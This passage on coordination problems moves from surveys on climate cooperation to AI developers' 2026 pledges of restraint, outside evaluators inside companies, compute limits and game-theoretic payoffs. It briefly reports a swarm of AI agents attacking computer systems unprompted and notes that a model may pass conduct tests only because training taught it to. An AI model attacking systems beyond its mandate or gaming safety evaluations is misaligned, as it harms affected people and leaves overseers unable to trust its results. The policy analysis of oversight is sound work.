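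Survey experiments avoid some of this difficulty by asking ordinary people what they would support under different conditions. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries. They found that most people who wanted their country to use less fossil fuel wanted it to do so whatever other countries did. But many were willing to penalise polluting countries through economic sanctions or public criticism, especially if those countries were breaking a treaty. People seem to prefer punishing a defector to defecting themselves, as did many players in public-goods experiments. The European Union's charge on the carbon content of certain imports puts similar pressure on other countries without increasing European emissions.

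In other surveys, foreign participation does affect support for climate agreements. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between pairs of possible agreements. Support rose with the number of countries taking part and fell as the cost to households rose. But Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer (2019) reported that learning that other countries had failed to keep their promises hardly reduced support for the Paris Agreement among Americans and Chinese.

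These results can be reconciled. People can prefer an agreement with many members because it would achieve more, and still not want their own country to give up when others fall short.

Doubt about others may have more influence on what people would give up themselves. In a 2024 study, Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Some 69% said they would contribute 1% of their income to fight climate change, but respondents thought, on average, that only 43% of people in their country would. Those who expected more of others were also more willing to contribute. The causation might run the other way, since people tend to assume that others share their views. If the correlation does reflect conditional cooperation, telling people the true figure would help at no cost, as it would in an assurance game.

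People give up nothing by answering a poll, and none of these surveys measures how ministers decide. A government that worries about losing factories to countries with laxer rules may insist on conditions that its voters do not care about. The surveys do weaken one version of the free-rider argument, that democratic leaders cannot act first because their voters will not accept it. Where the obstacle is a domestic industry that would lose money from any cut in emissions, better monitoring of other countries will not remove it.

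## Pledges of restraint among AI developers

During 2026 the companies building the most advanced AI systems promised to slow down or let outsiders check their work. No treaty or law required this, and by early December most of the promises were too new to judge.

In February, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, dropped the commitment in its safety policy to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This is the fear of receiving the payoff S, the result of holding back alone. The reversal also shows how weakly such a pledge binds the company that makes it.

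In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement supporting slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems without being asked to (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

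Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor the companies they are supposed to restrain.

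Sacks had a point about evidence, because endorsing restraint does little to show that a developer will practice it. A developer that meant to race would also like its rivals to slow down.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went a little further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed a law that would bar companies, for the first 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly better model to improve future models. Anthropic would experiment with a 14-day wait, and it delayed a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training a model) by six weeks. Amodei still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

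### What outsiders can check

| Commitment | Made by | What outsiders have to go on |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators with employee-like access** | Anthropic | Evaluators have worked in its offices and published findings |
| **Evaluators with employee-like access** | OpenAI | A promise from its chief executive |
| **Outside audits and board oversight** | Signers of a White House accord | A voluntary text |
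| **14-day wait and six-week delay** | Anthropic | The company's announcement |
| **Slower reinforcement learning** | Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies' own reports |

Reinforcement learning, in the last row, is a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compared them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Altman thought they were a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic seems to be the only company that has let such a team in. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started to give employee-like access to staff of METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models. It was also working with two other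 evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. METR had also piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but those were separate projects and don't show that the companies gave its staff comparable access.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, applies the idea more widely but in a weaker form. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies at the meeting. The accord calls for internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by company boards. It also covers protection against AI systems gaining access they should not have, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), which adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu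 (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of them limits the speed of development.

### An evaluator inside one company

METR's work at Anthropic is the first real indication of what an embedded evaluator can find out. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks there from mid-August, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI in research.

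METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with clear criteria for success) about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

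The main measurement, an index that combines many test scores, gave a speed-up of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. A limit on the rate of progress would be subject to the same uncertainty. If Anthropic had promised to stay below 1.5 times its earlier speed, it could have cited one analysis in its defence, and its rivals another to accuse it of cheating.

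Readers cannot fully judge the conclusion themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss and said that some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing secrets.

Coe and Vaynman found this dilemma in arms control, where inspectors who check for banned weapons may also learn how to attack a base. The redactions have a legitimate purpose, since publishing a faster way to train models would speed up the race, but rivals then have to trust METR's result without being able to check it.

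There are some grounds for trusting METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR took no payment from the company for it, and in May METR (2026) had publicly said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also caught a difference between two versions of the next report. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version described a speedup of more than twofold as plausible and included an indicator that implied a figure of 1.97.

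The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Whether or not the review prompted that statement, an outsider without access to the private report could not have made the comparison.

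The value of such findings depends partly on the terms of access. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications and may demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. For the November assessment, however, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, perhaps because the work began two months before the company announced the narrower terms.

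Access of this kind is closer to a separating signal than a public endorsement is. Any developer that grants it spends some time and takes some risk of leaks, but one that plans to break its promises also risks exposure. Broad redaction rights reduce the risk of exposure, which makes the signal less convincing.

METR's assessment still did not verify compliance with a limit on speed, because Anthropic had not agreed to one. It mainly made public how fast a leading developer was moving. Such information can make a close race more dangerous, as in the earlier example of two developers who cut corners once they know they are level. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is the use of AI to build better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the assessment led many people to expect faster progress. Those people may have included Anthropic's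 rivals.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. Anthropic says it encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues. A dispute at OpenAI in October raised doubts about how safe it is for staff there to do so.

OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that all three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he did it. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's statements to staff about the firings had discouraged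 open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. An employee can have a duty to talk to an evaluator and still disclose something improperly. But if employees don't know which disclosures are allowed, cautious employees will say less, and the evaluator may not notice what it is missing. An agreement on embedded evaluators would therefore need to state what employees may disclose and who settles disputes about it.

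### What a limit could be checked against

Developers that agreed to slow down would need something to measure, and computing power seems the natural choice because advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which governments can trace. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitoring those above 10²². The agreement would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips outside monitored facilities.

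The number of operations used to train a model is a poor guide to its capability. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically overestimated the computing power used to train them.

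Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a fixed limit on training compute would quickly become less restrictive, because developers could match a model's capabilities a year later with about a sixth of the compute.

| Years after the limit takes effect | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
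| **What 10²⁴ operations achieve, in operations with today's methods** | 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| **Limit that would hold capability constant** | 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

After three years, a developer that obeyed the fixed limit could match the results of a training run larger than those used for most of the Claude models of 2026. Preventing this would require lowering the limit below the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. They foresee the problem and would also restrict research on algorithms. That would slow the erosion of the limit's effect, but such research is much harder to detect than a data center.

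A limit on capability itself would avoid the erosion, if anyone could measure capability reliably. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the science is ready. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies do not make the kind of standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. A model may score well on tests of its conduct just because its training taught it to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks it may be too early to talk of verifying and auditing.

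The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Kaplan's findings don't count against this proposal in the same way, since he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Inspectors would have to distinguish chips running experiments from chips serving customers, probably by examining records inside the company. Research would also become more efficient under the cap, so the cap would slow progress but not hold it at a fixed level.

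Amodei's waiting period is easier to check in one respect, because an embedded evaluator could compare the date when a model was ready with the date when researchers first used it to build the next one. But the rule applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements, unless the rule counted them together. Evaluators would also have to see every internal model, including any the company had not told them about.

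### Which game the developers are playing

The effect that better verification would have on developers' behavior depends on their payoffs. Suppose each of two developers values its future at 10, and a catastrophe would reduce that to 0. If only one races, it gains a lead worth g and the other loses g. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both hold back, 25% if one races and 30% if both race, so a single racing developer creates most of the danger.

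| Value of the lead (g) | T | R | P | S | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 7.1 | Hold back whatever its rival does |
| 1.5 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 6.4 | Hold back if its trust is at least 42% |
| 2.5 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 5.6 | Hold back if its trust is at least 92% |
| 4 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 4.5 | Race, unless detection is at least 29% likely |

The second and third rows are assurance games, and the last is a prisoner's dilemma. Only the value of the lead differs between the rows, so two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about which game the developers are playing. The detection figure assumes that the rival responds in time by racing too.

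Beliefs about the danger matter just as much. A developer that puts each of the risks at a fifth of these levels (1%, 5% and 6%) is in a prisoner's dilemma even if the lead is worth only 1.5, and deterring it takes a 67% chance of detection. A worried developer facing such a sceptic prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, but has reason to expect its rival to race, so it will race too, out of fear. The outcome also depends on how much risk a single racer adds. If one racer raises the risk only to 15%, a lead worth 1.5 produces a game of Chicken instead.

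The public statements of 2026 fit an assurance game best. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all said they wanted the industry to slow down, and Anthropic justified its February decision by citing the danger of stopping alone. But a developer tempted to defect would say the same things, and the companies have strong commercial reasons to stay ahead. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn.

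Amodei answers temptation with what he calls a race to the top, in which a company that adopts a good practice attracts employees and customers, and competitors copy the practice to win them back. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. In the table, this adds a reward for restraint. A reward of 1.5 would turn the last row into an assurance game, and one above 2.5 would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did.

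Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators is an example of such copying, at least in words. But the reward depends on recruits and customers seeing what a company does, and they can more easily see whether it admits evaluators than how fast its secret research is moving. The reward may therefore work better for encouraging safety practices than for slowing development.

Amodei accepts that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. His critics think this defeats the purpose. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as good practice, and that its idea of good practice is still woefully inadequate. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused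 it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than a thousand people signed it within a week.

Critics may be right that Anthropic's conduct has sped up the race, but a developer can race while sincerely calling for restraint. In an assurance game, a party that prefers mutual restraint still races if it expects others to defect. A developer that never intended to stop would act the same way, so Anthropic's behaviour under an agreement would be better evidence of its intentions than its behaviour without one.

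### How much slowing is worth having

The size of the step also affects developers' incentives, since a developer gives up less of its lead with a short delay than with a long one. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what each of Amodei's measures would achieve.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
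|---|---|---|
| **14-day wait, kept up throughout** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| **60 to 90-day wait** | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, the six-week postponement of one pretraining run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait also relies on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

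The steps Anthropic has taken on its own are therefore small. Like the shallow treaties that Downs and colleagues describe, they would be easy to follow even with little enforcement, and following them would be little evidence of whether developers would accept a delay of years. Lifland still values the 14-day wait as practice for something longer.

Amodei thinks even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk if developers used them to make AI safer. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years. This disagreement is about how hard the technical problem is, and monitoring would not settle it.

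The length of the wait determines what to do about China, though. Scher and colleagues estimate that if American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A 14-day wait uses little of that lead, while the 60 to 90-day wait could use most of it. Chinese developers may also slow somewhat if they rely on ideas from American ones. Amodei himself wrote that democracies can pace their development only while they hold a lead, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead. Sacks and others object to giving up any of the lead.

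An agreement with China could limit both countries while leaving the gap between them roughly unchanged. Amodei claims that under such an agreement, slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles and left each side its deterrent. The claim is plausible if both sides comply, but a country that secretly continued at full speed while its rival slowed down could gain a large advantage. The comparison also makes AI agreements look easier to verify than they are, since satellites could count missile silos but nothing similar can yet count improvements to an algorithm.

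Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. A pause would certainly be a bigger sacrifice than a speech, but to convince Beijing, it would have to be a bigger sacrifice than an American government planning to restart in secret would accept. A pause of a few weeks is probably too short for that.

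### When competitors may not agree

Antitrust law is an obstacle to pledges even among American developers. It forbids many agreements between competitors to limit output, and a pact to improve products more slowly could look much like a cartel. Amodei says some of the most helpful coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support. Altman says OpenAI does not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety.

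They may both be right, because they are talking about different acts. A company can admit evaluators or delay its own model without consulting anyone. A promise to slow down if, and only if, named rivals do so would protect a company from holding back alone, but it is much closer to an agreement between competitors. The law therefore leaves developers most free to make unconditional pledges, which a rival can exploit.

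The suspicion behind the law is also reasonable, because leading companies could use a safety pact to protect their profits or keep out newcomers, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the pact was meant for that or for safety. A government rule that applied to every developer would remove the need for a private pact, much as a league rule on helmets means hockey players don't have to trust each other to wear them. Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments and embedded evaluators at all frontier companies and let the government block dangerous training runs. Lifland supports these provisions but expects disputes over which runs are too dangerous.
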